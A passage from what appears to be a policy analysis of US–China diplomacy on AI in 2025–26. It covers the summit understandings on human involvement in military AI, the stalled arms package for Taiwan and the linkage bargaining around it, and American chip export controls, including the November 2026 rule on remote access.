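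Bessent described the second understanding to CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives three versions of it:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

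The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at a missile. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so it would allow AI to run much of the fighting afterwards. All three are also weaker in one respect than the Lima statement, which required human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a recommendation they have no time to check.

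*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. No agreed text seems to have appeared. In September readers could compare two official versions, but for Shenzhen they can only compare Bessent's versions with each other and with Xi's broader appeal for human control.

A CNN report shows that human involvement may guarantee little. According to 陈's summary, American forces on patrol prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report described its cargo as nuclear material. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Just before the operation, an officer reread the intelligence report and discovered that AI had helped write it. People were involved throughout, so boarding the ship would still have satisfied any of Bessent's three versions of the rule. But a person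 also caught the mistake, which is a fair argument for having the rule.

### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent thought the military understanding would last because a rule that humans must be involved in launching a major operation had "nothing to do with competition", even though the two countries would go on competing for supremacy in AI. In terms of the earlier bargaining examples, each side gains from the rule itself, so neither needs a concession elsewhere in return.

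This argument is convincing for the narrowest version of an agreement. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, and agreeing to prevent that does not change the balance of power. The 1963 test ban survived Khrushchev's attempt to link it to a political guarantee for a similar reason.

The argument weakens as the rule gets stricter. If a person had to approve every target, the country with the faster automated weapons would lose some of its advantage. Early in 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make American forces "AI-first" in training, intelligence and combat. A strict rule would hinder that plan, and the Pentagon might reasonably ask what China was giving up in exchange.

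In September Bessent also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the CNBC interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This view of the race is consistent with the military rule only because the rule does not affect that lead. Someone who believes that the race matters more than anything else will reject an agreement that might slow his own side down, however dangerous the technology becomes.

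The timing offers some evidence for Bessent's view. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier. But Xi had other reasons to go ahead, since he was hosting the whole summit and both leaders wanted to preserve their trade truce.

They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce would probably be settled there. Neither government appears to have announced anything on AI for that meeting.

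### What the promises have in common

The table lists what each meeting added and what had come of it by early December 2026.

| Meeting | Promise | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | Officials' time | One round, in Geneva |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None announced | None | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost none, since neither is known to have planned otherwise | Neither side can check |
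| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Officials' time | Talks in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI Dialogue, with an exchange in November | Officials' time | No separate round confirmed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel | Low to set up, possibly high to use | No public evidence of use |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | None until somebody defines them | No published text |
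| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Low in the narrowest version | No published text, and hard to check |

Everything in the table requires little of either country, is procedural or is hard to verify, and several of the promises are all three. No promise limits how capable a model either country may build or how much computing power it may use, and none sets requirements that companies must meet before releasing a model. By contrast, the Washington naval treaty of 1922 listed by name the battleships that each country could keep. The exchange of testing methods comes closest to a practical safety measure, but only the American side has mentioned it in public.

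The promises have been possible partly because neither government has had to ask its armed forces or its AI companies to give up anything important, so neither has needed anything in return for agreeing. But promises that require so little are also easy to neglect. The talks that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023 lapsed after one meeting, though no major crisis had interrupted them.

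## Taiwan as a price for cooperation

A more demanding AI deal might depend on political concessions, most obviously over Taiwan. China has repeatedly suspended talks on other subjects to protest American support for the island. In May 2026 Trump openly described an arms sale to Taiwan as a bargaining chip, so both governments have now linked Taiwan to other issues.

### What Beijing asks for

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated there. Beijing claims Taiwan and says it may take the island by force. The United States switched its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 but still sells weapons to Taiwan, and China wants those sales to stop.

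China also wants Washington to change its wording. American officials have usually said they "do not support" independence for Taiwan. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged Trump to switch to "opposing" it. According to *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026), this was Xi's first public request for the change, though China had asked privately in 2025.

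A government that does not support independence can stay out of the matter, but one that opposes it might have to act to prevent it, or at least take Beijing's side in an argument about what counts as a step towards it. Jennifer Welch, who worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council, told Gan and Jiang that Beijing would use the new wording to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support.

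Trump does not appear to have given Xi the stronger wording. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted that the American summary of the September visit left out Taiwan, unlike the Chinese one. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xinhua reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's minister for mainland affairs disputed even that, saying that initial checks showed the report to be untrue, and left it to Washington to explain.

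If Trump did make the remark, he was repeating an old American position. A Chinese academic quoted by Global Times still thought it important that Washington was now taking this position publicly rather than privately. But the public learned of the remark from the Chinese government's account of a private meeting.

### What a president can give

Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States will provide the weapons Taiwan needs to maintain "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress are to decide which weapons those are, based solely on Taiwan's needs. The Act does not commit American forces to defend the island. It also sets no quantities or deadlines, so a president can delay a sale for a long time without clearly breaking the law. A promise to end all sales would contradict the Act, which only Congress can change.

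In August 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration said in a joint communiqué with China that it intended to gradually reduce US arms sales to Taiwan. Reagan wrote in a private memorandum that the reduction depended entirely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. China never accepted that condition. The two governments therefore disagreed about what they had exchanged, much as the Kaiser and the British did after Haldane's visit.

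Reagan also sent Taiwan a set of statements known as the Six Assurances. In two of them, the United States said that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales or to consult Beijing about them. In the others, it said that it would not mediate between the two sides or press Taiwan to negotiate, and that it had not agreed to revise the Act or changed its position on sovereignty over the island. Congress endorsed the assurances in resolutions passed in 2016, but they are not binding law.

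Trump has tested the assurance about consultation. His ambassador to China, David Perdue, said in September that Trump and Xi were still talking about future sales to Taiwan (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). According to Perdue, Trump at one point asked Xi whether he would like to buy American weapons himself. Taiwan had good reason to read the assurance as a promise about the future, but taken literally it only describes what the United States had agreed to by 1982, so Trump could say that he has not broken it.

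Congress has more power to stop an arms sale than to start one. The president must notify Congress of a large sale, and Congress can then vote to block it. Congress has no similar procedure for forcing a president to make a sale. It could pass a new law requiring one, but it would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

A president can therefore delay arms sales to Taiwan without anyone's approval, but he cannot end them permanently. He can also change the official wording on independence by himself, though his successor could change it back. China would have to consider this before offering much in return for either concession.

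### The channels China cut in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. President Biden had said publicly that the military thought the trip was a bad idea, but he had no authority to forbid it. China held large military exercises around the island and, on 5 August, cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States.

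| Contact | What China did in August 2022 | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | Telephone call in September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Leaders agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended | Leaders agreed to resume in November 2023 |

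The other three concerned crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. China was using blocking linkage as a protest, since none of these subjects had anything to do with Pelosi's trip.

The meetings on safety at sea were much like the annual US–Soviet meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, but China cancelled its meetings over a politician's visit. Its forces were becoming more active around Taiwan at the time, which made an accident more likely. Chinese officials have sometimes argued that safety rules only encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer. If they believe that, they lose less by cancelling the meetings than an American officer might expect.

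China got little for its protest. The United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan and did not change its policy. But the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei, perhaps partly because of China's reaction in 2022.

The climate talks resumed within months, but the defence talks took well over a year. Taiwan was only one reason for the delay. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and for much of that year China's defence minister was under American sanctions. Biden and Xi agreed at their Woodside meeting in November 2023 to restore military contacts and to hold talks on AI.

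### The arms-control talks of 2024

That same month, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first consultations on nuclear arms control in years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss nuclear weapons while it had other disagreements with the United States.

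Suspending the talks probably let China protest without losing much that it valued, like walking away from the hotline in the earlier bargaining example. China had a far smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States and had shown little interest in limiting it. American officials had already complained that China had not responded to the proposals they made in November.

But the suspension was narrower than the one in 2022, because China did not cut off the restored military contacts. Four months later in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was evidently still willing to make a promise about nuclear weapons and AI while it refused to let its arms-control officials meet their American counterparts. A quarrel over Taiwan may disrupt regular meetings of specialists more easily than a single sentence agreed by two presidents, because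 either government can cancel the meetings.

### The $14 billion package

In December 2025 the United States approved a record arms package for Taiwan, worth about $11 billion. China responded with live-fire exercises around the island. Xi still welcomed Trump to Beijing five months later and agreed to open talks on AI.

A second package, worth $14 billion, has been waiting much longer for approval. It includes Patriot missiles, an all-round radar and a command system for the air defences Taiwan is building against a Chinese attack, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). In May Taiwan's parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill that should pay for it. By early August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, expected Trump to submit the sale soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*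 (2026).

Trump did not submit the package. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing "is believed to have warned" Washington in mid-September that it would call off Xi's visit if the United States approved the sale. Neither government appears to have confirmed the warning, but it would have been credible. The visit was going to produce tariff cuts and the SI Dialogue, so both countries stood to lose if it was cancelled, but a sale of this size might have angered Xi enough to accept the loss.

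At about the same time, sources told the *South China Morning Post* that the White House might delay the arms sale until after the leaders' meetings in November and December. One said that Trump had considered postponing it until late 2028 or January 2029, the end of his term, but that officials and politicians who favour a harder line on China had strongly resisted (summarised in 楊, *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理？*, 2026). By October an American official thought it much more likely that Washington would split the package into smaller sales. Taiwan's defence minister said he had heard nothing about this (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be*, 2026).

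On 10 November the Taiwanese newspaper 台灣大紀元, in *對台軍售卡關 美智庫示警川普 4大代價* (2026), reported that Congress had informally cleared the package but that the White House had not sent the formal notification required for the sale to proceed. A week later, ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet for a* (2026) described the package as stalled, while the $11 billion package was going ahead. On 5 December the broadcaster TVBS, in *出席台積電典禮後赴雷根圖書館 川普鬆口談140億美元對台軍售*, reported that Trump had begun to speak more openly about the sale.

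A missile shortage is another possible explanation for the delay. The United States has been using up missiles in its war with Iran, and American officials said in May that they were checking whether enough remained. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert quoted by ABC News, does not think the delays are political, because manufacturers cannot produce so many missiles quickly. But a shortage explains slow deliveries better than it explains the missing approval, since the United States could approve the sale now and deliver the weapons later, as it often has. Taiwan received the first two of its long-delayed F-16V fighters only in October 2026, and is still waiting for American weapons worth almost $30 billion.

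### A "very good negotiating chip"

Trump gave his own explanation after leaving Beijing in May. Asked on Fox News whether he would approve the package, he said, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China," and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) noted that he did not say what he wanted in return, but had been pushing China to buy more American goods and help pressure Iran.

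Such an exchange could work as enabling linkage between Washington and Beijing, because China cares a great deal about the weapons and Trump seems to care less about them than about exports. But Taiwan would bear much of the burden and have no say in the deal. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Fortune that Taiwan feared being bargained over in talks it was not part of.

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Andrew Harding (2026) argues that Trump should base arms sales to Taiwan on its security needs and American law, and should not use them as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. His legal argument is strong because the Taiwan Relations Act requires the president to consider only what Taiwan needs, and a president who withheld missiles to secure soybean sales would also be considering trade.

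Harding also doubts that China would deliver its side of a bargain. By September its promised purchases of American farm goods had only recently picked up, and a deal for Boeing aircraft was reportedly collapsing. This suggests that Trump would be unwise to give up something valuable before China delivers. It does not prove that China cheated him, because China had not promised these purchases in return for a delay to the weapons, at least not publicly.

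It is also unclear when the US concessions would end. Trump and Xi expected to meet four times in 2026, and China could ask for another delay before each meeting. In August, observers quoted in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal ahead of Xi summit* (2026) said that Trump might be "miscalculating" if he used the arms package to pressure Beijing.

In Trump's defence, earlier presidents also timed arms sales to avoid spoiling summits. Barack Obama visited Beijing in November 2009 and approved a $6.4 billion sale two months later, and China then suspended military exchanges. But Obama did not say publicly that the sale depended on China. Trump did, which invited Beijing to make an offer and gave Taiwan a reason to worry even if he eventually approves everything. Perdue has since insisted that Trump has not changed American policy, according to The Jerusalem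 Post's *Taipei official*.

### Taiwan and the neutrality pledge

In both the neutrality pledge of 1912 and the Chinese requests, a rival asks a great power to loosen its ties to a smaller or weaker friend.

| Question | Neutrality pledge, 1912 | Terms on Taiwan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and for what? | Germany, for a British promise to stay out of a war | China, for an end to arms sales and a statement opposing independence |
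| What is on offer in return? | Slower shipbuilding | Smoother summits and perhaps trade or help with Iran |
| Who pays? | Britain, but France more | The United States, but Taiwan more |
| Which third party is exposed? | France, a great power with other options | Taiwan, which relies on American weapons |
| What does ambiguity do? | Gives both Germany and France a reason for caution | Gives both Beijing and Taipei a reason for caution |
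| What is hard to reverse? | The loss of French confidence | Lost delivery time and the loss of Taiwanese confidence |

Taiwan has fewer ways to punish the United States than France had to punish Britain. It could come to terms with Beijing, but most of its people do not want to live under Chinese rule. American allies such as Japan and the Philippines are in a better position to respond. If they concluded that Washington would trade away a partner's weapons, they might cooperate less with American forces or arm themselves faster. Washington could therefore underestimate the harm from such a concession if it considered only what Taiwan could do in response.

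The United States refuses to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, much as Grey kept Britain's intentions vague before 1914. This policy creates uncertainty. In polls over the past five years, about half of the Taiwanese public expected American troops to come if China invaded.

Unlike a neutrality pledge, a statement opposing independence would not end this ambiguity, because the United States could still defend Taiwan against an invasion. But the statement might cause the same kind of trouble as the German aggressor condition would have. A Chinese law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes, and Beijing already calls Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, a diehard supporter of independence. In a crisis, China could say that Lai had brought the war on himself by pursuing independence, which Washington also opposed. American leaders would then have to decide within days whether he had, just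 as British ministers would have had to decide whether Germany was the aggressor. Those who wanted to stay out of the war could cite the US statement in support.

A delay to an arms sale is easier to reverse than a neutrality pledge, since the president can approve the weapons at any time, but they arrive years after approval. Su Tzu-yun, a military expert in Taipei, told eNCA that "Taiwan is racing against time", because the systems are useful only after production, delivery and training. Each year of delay therefore leaves Taiwan weaker several years from now, and a future president cannot recover the lost time by approving the weapons faster.

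### Where the comparison fails

Germany offered to build its fleet more slowly in return for the pledge it wanted from Britain, but there is no public evidence that China has offered any limit on AI in exchange for American concessions on Taiwan. The published results of the September summit do not connect the two subjects, and the American aims reported in May were about trade and Iran. China may have made an offer in private, but it had little reason to. Trump was already holding back weapons for Taiwan, so China would have been accepting a limit on AI in exchange for something it was getting anyway.

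Washington has not asked for such an exchange either. In 1912 Britain badly wanted fewer German ships and had to decide what to offer in return. In 2026 Trump did not want limits on American AI companies, and a limit on Chinese companies alone was not a realistic aim. The two governments were discussing warnings and testing methods, which both could want for their own sake, so there was no large concession on AI to balance with one on Taiwan.

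The comparison also fails on the political promise. Germany wanted Britain to stay out of a war, and neither of China's two public requests goes that far. Ending arms sales would make Taiwan easier to conquer, but it would not stop the United States from fighting. China also claims Taiwan as its own territory, while Germany made no such claim to France. Chinese leaders would find it very hard to give up that claim in return for money or technology, so most of the bargaining has to be about what the United States does.

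Taiwan also matters to AI more directly than France mattered to battleships. Its companies make more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including those used for AI. A war could cut off that supply, and a Chinese conquest could put whatever remained under Beijing's control. An agreement to report accidents can leave the chip supply aside, but a limit on each country's computing power could not, because the two governments would need to know what would happen to the limit if control of the factories changed. Haas would have called Taiwan's link to a computing limit substantive and its link to accident reporting merely tactical.

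### Separation, or a price already paid

The AI talks went ahead between May and November 2026, and Trump held back the weapons throughout. The two governments may have separated AI from Taiwan, or China may have cooperated because it was getting the delay it wanted.

The warning in September supports the second explanation. If Beijing really threatened to cancel the summit, approving the weapons would probably have prevented the SI Dialogue from starting on 25 September, even though nobody had made AI part of the dispute. Analysts cited by Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington could keep waiting because the two leaders still had two more meetings to come that year. On this view, Trump was holding back the weapons to secure the summits as a whole, and the AI talks were only one part of them.

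There is also evidence that AI talks and arms sales to Taiwan are separate issues. Xi agreed to the talks in May, five months after the United States approved the $11 billion package, so that sale had not made cooperation on AI impossible. He also met Trump in Shenzhen just after Washington had tightened its chip rules. And if missile shortages or trade caused most of the delay, Trump would have held back the weapons even without talks on AI.

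The evidence best fits a concession on arms for Taiwan made to improve relations with China in general, from which the AI talks benefited. Trump found the concession easy to make because he cared less about the weapons than Congress did and because most of the harm fell on Taiwan. A president who cared more about Taiwan might refuse to make it. No large arms sale has yet taken place during the AI talks, which began only in September, after the December 2025 package.

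That test could come after the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when Trump will have no more meetings with Xi scheduled for 2026 that a sale could disrupt. If he approved the weapons and Chinese officials still attended the next round of the SI Dialogue, that would be much better evidence of separation than anything that happened while the sale was on hold. Splitting the package into smaller sales would make the test less severe, since China has usually reacted less strongly to those, although a series of fairly small sales led it to suspend the nuclear consultations in 2024.

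## Chip export controls as rivalry, bargaining tool and safety measure

Chips are harder than Taiwan to keep out of talks on AI because a ban on selling them to China, unlike a missile sale to Taipei, affects how large a model Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. Washington loosened some of its chip controls after a trade truce in 2025, then tightened others three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

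### One product with three uses

Developers train an advanced model by running thousands of chips together, often for months. A company with more chips, or faster ones, can train a larger model or finish sooner, so the supply of chips affects which country leads in AI. Chips are also among the most valuable goods American companies could sell to China. If the two governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, they would probably have to count chips and hours of use, because a model's abilities are hard to measure before it is finished.

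Battleship tonnage had two of these uses in 1922, as a measure of naval strength and as the unit of the limit. But by then Japan was building its own battleships, whereas Chinese companies still want chips from American designers. China would therefore be negotiating a limit on computing power with the country that already restricts its access to chips.

### From the first controls to the Busan truce

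The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, first broadly restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, it said it wanted to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs told its clients that the new rules were "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at impairing its chip industry. That is a much broader aim than keeping certain chips out of weapons. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

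The Trump administration's policy was less consistent. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. In May it said it would not enforce Biden's last chip rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. On 29 September it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list.

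China responded on 9 October by announcing severe new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. It was threatening to restrict American supply chains roughly as Washington had restricted Chinese ones. Foreign manufacturers would have needed Chinese permission to export some goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the buyer meant to use the material for advanced chips or for AI with military potential.

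Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended the new rare-earth controls and the minerals ban, and the United States suspended the ownership rule and cut some tariffs. This was enabling linkage, since each government gave up a restriction to end one that hurt it more. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers had few alternatives.

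The truce was to last a year, but the two leaders have extended it to 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The H200 licences

After the Busan meeting, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip well ahead of the H20 but behind Nvidia's newest products. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped refusing such sales by default and began to judge each application separately, under extra security conditions. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

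By 11 May the Bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These House committee figures, reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), include 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

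In July an American trade official said that very few chips had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he put down to China's efforts to build its own chips.

Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Either customs relented during the autumn or the block was never complete. If an H200 cost around $30,000, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

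Chinese companies still wanted American chips despite Beijing's caution about the H200, and many were renting better ones abroad. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. In under two years, Aivres sent more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips to South-East Asia, where they ended up serving Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba.

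Permission to buy the H200 is therefore a weak bargaining offer from Washington, because American officials are most reluctant to sell the chips that Chinese companies want most.

### What the November rule requires

Renting had been legal because since 2009 the Bureau had not treated selling computing power over a network as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still use one located in Malaysia.

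The Bureau issued a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent there count too.
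- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the required reports are made.
- Chip designers in some countries have fewer ways to show that the chips they order from foreign factories fall outside the controls.
- The Bureau formally cancels Biden's worldwide licensing system.

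Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may be unable to buy restricted chips in future. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, which the Bureau does not consider a comparable threat.

The threshold for a "significant volume" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that roughly multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. Data centres count together if they share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is far fewer than the tens of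 thousands of chips in a leading laboratory's largest training runs, and about a hundredth of the number Washington had licensed Alibaba to buy. But the threshold only determines who must apply. The Bureau will review applications case by case and could approve much larger amounts.

The Bureau says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The dangers it lists include more effective weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. These are all things a rival might do on purpose. The list omits accidents and loss of control, which the AI talks are partly meant to address.

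In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the AI talks. Six days before the rule came out, he gave his speech in New York on cooperating with China against shared risks. Washington may treat chips and AI safety as separate issues, but the same officials handle both.

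### Condemnation and a two-month extension

On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The American terms published after Busan did not rule out new chip controls, but China evidently thought the truce implied some restraint.

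Two days later Xi met Trump anyway, and they reached their understandings on guardrails and military AI. On 24 November, three days before the suspension of its minerals ban was due to end, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The previous suspension had lasted a year. China also kept its ban on selling such materials to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

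China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, because it would not have had to announce anything new. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but that "we do have many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said China was compartmentalising the dispute and kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

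Zhao was talking about keeping the chip dispute apart from the trade truce, not about a policy of protecting talks on AI safety. A month earlier, after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, the Commerce Ministry had linked US restrictions to the AI dialogue. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry demanded an end to the restrictions and, in the same sentence, urged the United States to make good use of the dialogue. China did not threaten to leave the dialogue, and it may well want to use it to complain about export controls, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

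China's wish to protect the truce better explains the minerals decision. Analysts noted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date roughly matches the truce's other deadlines. Xi also faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, which gives him reason to want a quiet year with Washington. On the same day as the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a promise from the May summit.

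Still, the longer record gives some support to separation.

| American step | Chinese response | Next meeting of the two presidents |
|---|---|---|
| First broad controls, October 2022 | A complaint to the World Trade Organization | Bali, five weeks later: climate talks to resume |
| Tighter limits, October 2023 | Export permits for graphite | Woodside, four weeks later: agreement to hold AI talks |
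| Memory and more tools, December 2024 | The minerals ban | None before Biden left office |
| Blacklist extended to subsidiaries, September 2025 | The rare-earth controls | Busan, a month later: the truce |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Condemnation and a threat of countermeasures | Shenzhen, three days later: understandings on AI |

China cancelled meetings over Taiwan, but in disputes over chips it mostly used trade measures of its own and let the meetings go ahead. Restricting mineral exports is a more effective way to retaliate because it hurts American manufacturers, whereas cancelling a safety meeting would hurt nobody in particular. China may have kept the AI talks going partly because it had this stronger option.

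The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and China gave up almost nothing in the AI promises it made at Woodside and Shenzhen. The coming winter will be a better test. The truce expires on 10 January, the minerals suspension expires on 27 January, and the deadline for data centres falls three weeks after that. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, due to finish by the end of 2026, could bring new tariffs. If the truce broke down and the two countries still held their AI dialogue, that would be good evidence that the dialogue is separate from the truce.

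Bessent may be trying to prevent a breakdown. On 20 November he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. If Zhao is right about Beijing's switch, that was useful for Chinese officials to hear.

### Refusing to trade chips at all

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, holds that the United States should not bargain over its best chips. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the November rule and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

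The commitment problem is the strongest argument for this position. If China stopped keeping a safety agreement it had made in return for chips, the United States could halt new deliveries but could not recover the chips already in Chinese data centres, which would work for years. The neutrality pledge would have had the same drawback for Britain in 1912.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued for selling chips to China, though not in exchange for safety commitments. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. The usual argument for selling is that Chinese companies will otherwise buy Chinese chips, and the revenue will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. But China restricted imports of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, so it seems determined to build its own industry whether or not the US sells.

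A better reply to Moolenaar is that China can partly get around the controls, and a concession loses its value if the other side can get the same thing without it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the new rule stops China from renting computing power abroad, American permission becomes more valuable and Washington has more to bargain with. Otherwise, refusing to bargain over the controls will protect less than Moolenaar hopes.

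Congress could take this choice away from the president. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Such a law would limit the president's discretion, much as the Jackson–Vanik amendment did. It would make American threats to withhold chips more believable, but it would also make American offers to supply them less believable.

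### Chips in return for safety commitments

Neither government appears to have publicly proposed easing the controls in return for safety commitments that the other side could check, but the idea follows naturally from the theory of enabling linkage. China would give up some freedom to develop AI as it likes, the United States would give up some control over chip supply, and each would get something it values more.

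Chips have an advantage over a neutrality pledge as a concession because a government can hand them over in small amounts. Washington could license a few thousand at a time and check whether China was keeping its side of the deal before licensing more. Chips also become outdated within a few years, which gives the buyer a reason to keep the deal going. The H200 scheme shows that the Bureau can already attach conditions to sales and approve limited volumes. But those conditions covered who would use the chips and for what, and did not require the Chinese government to change its AI policy.

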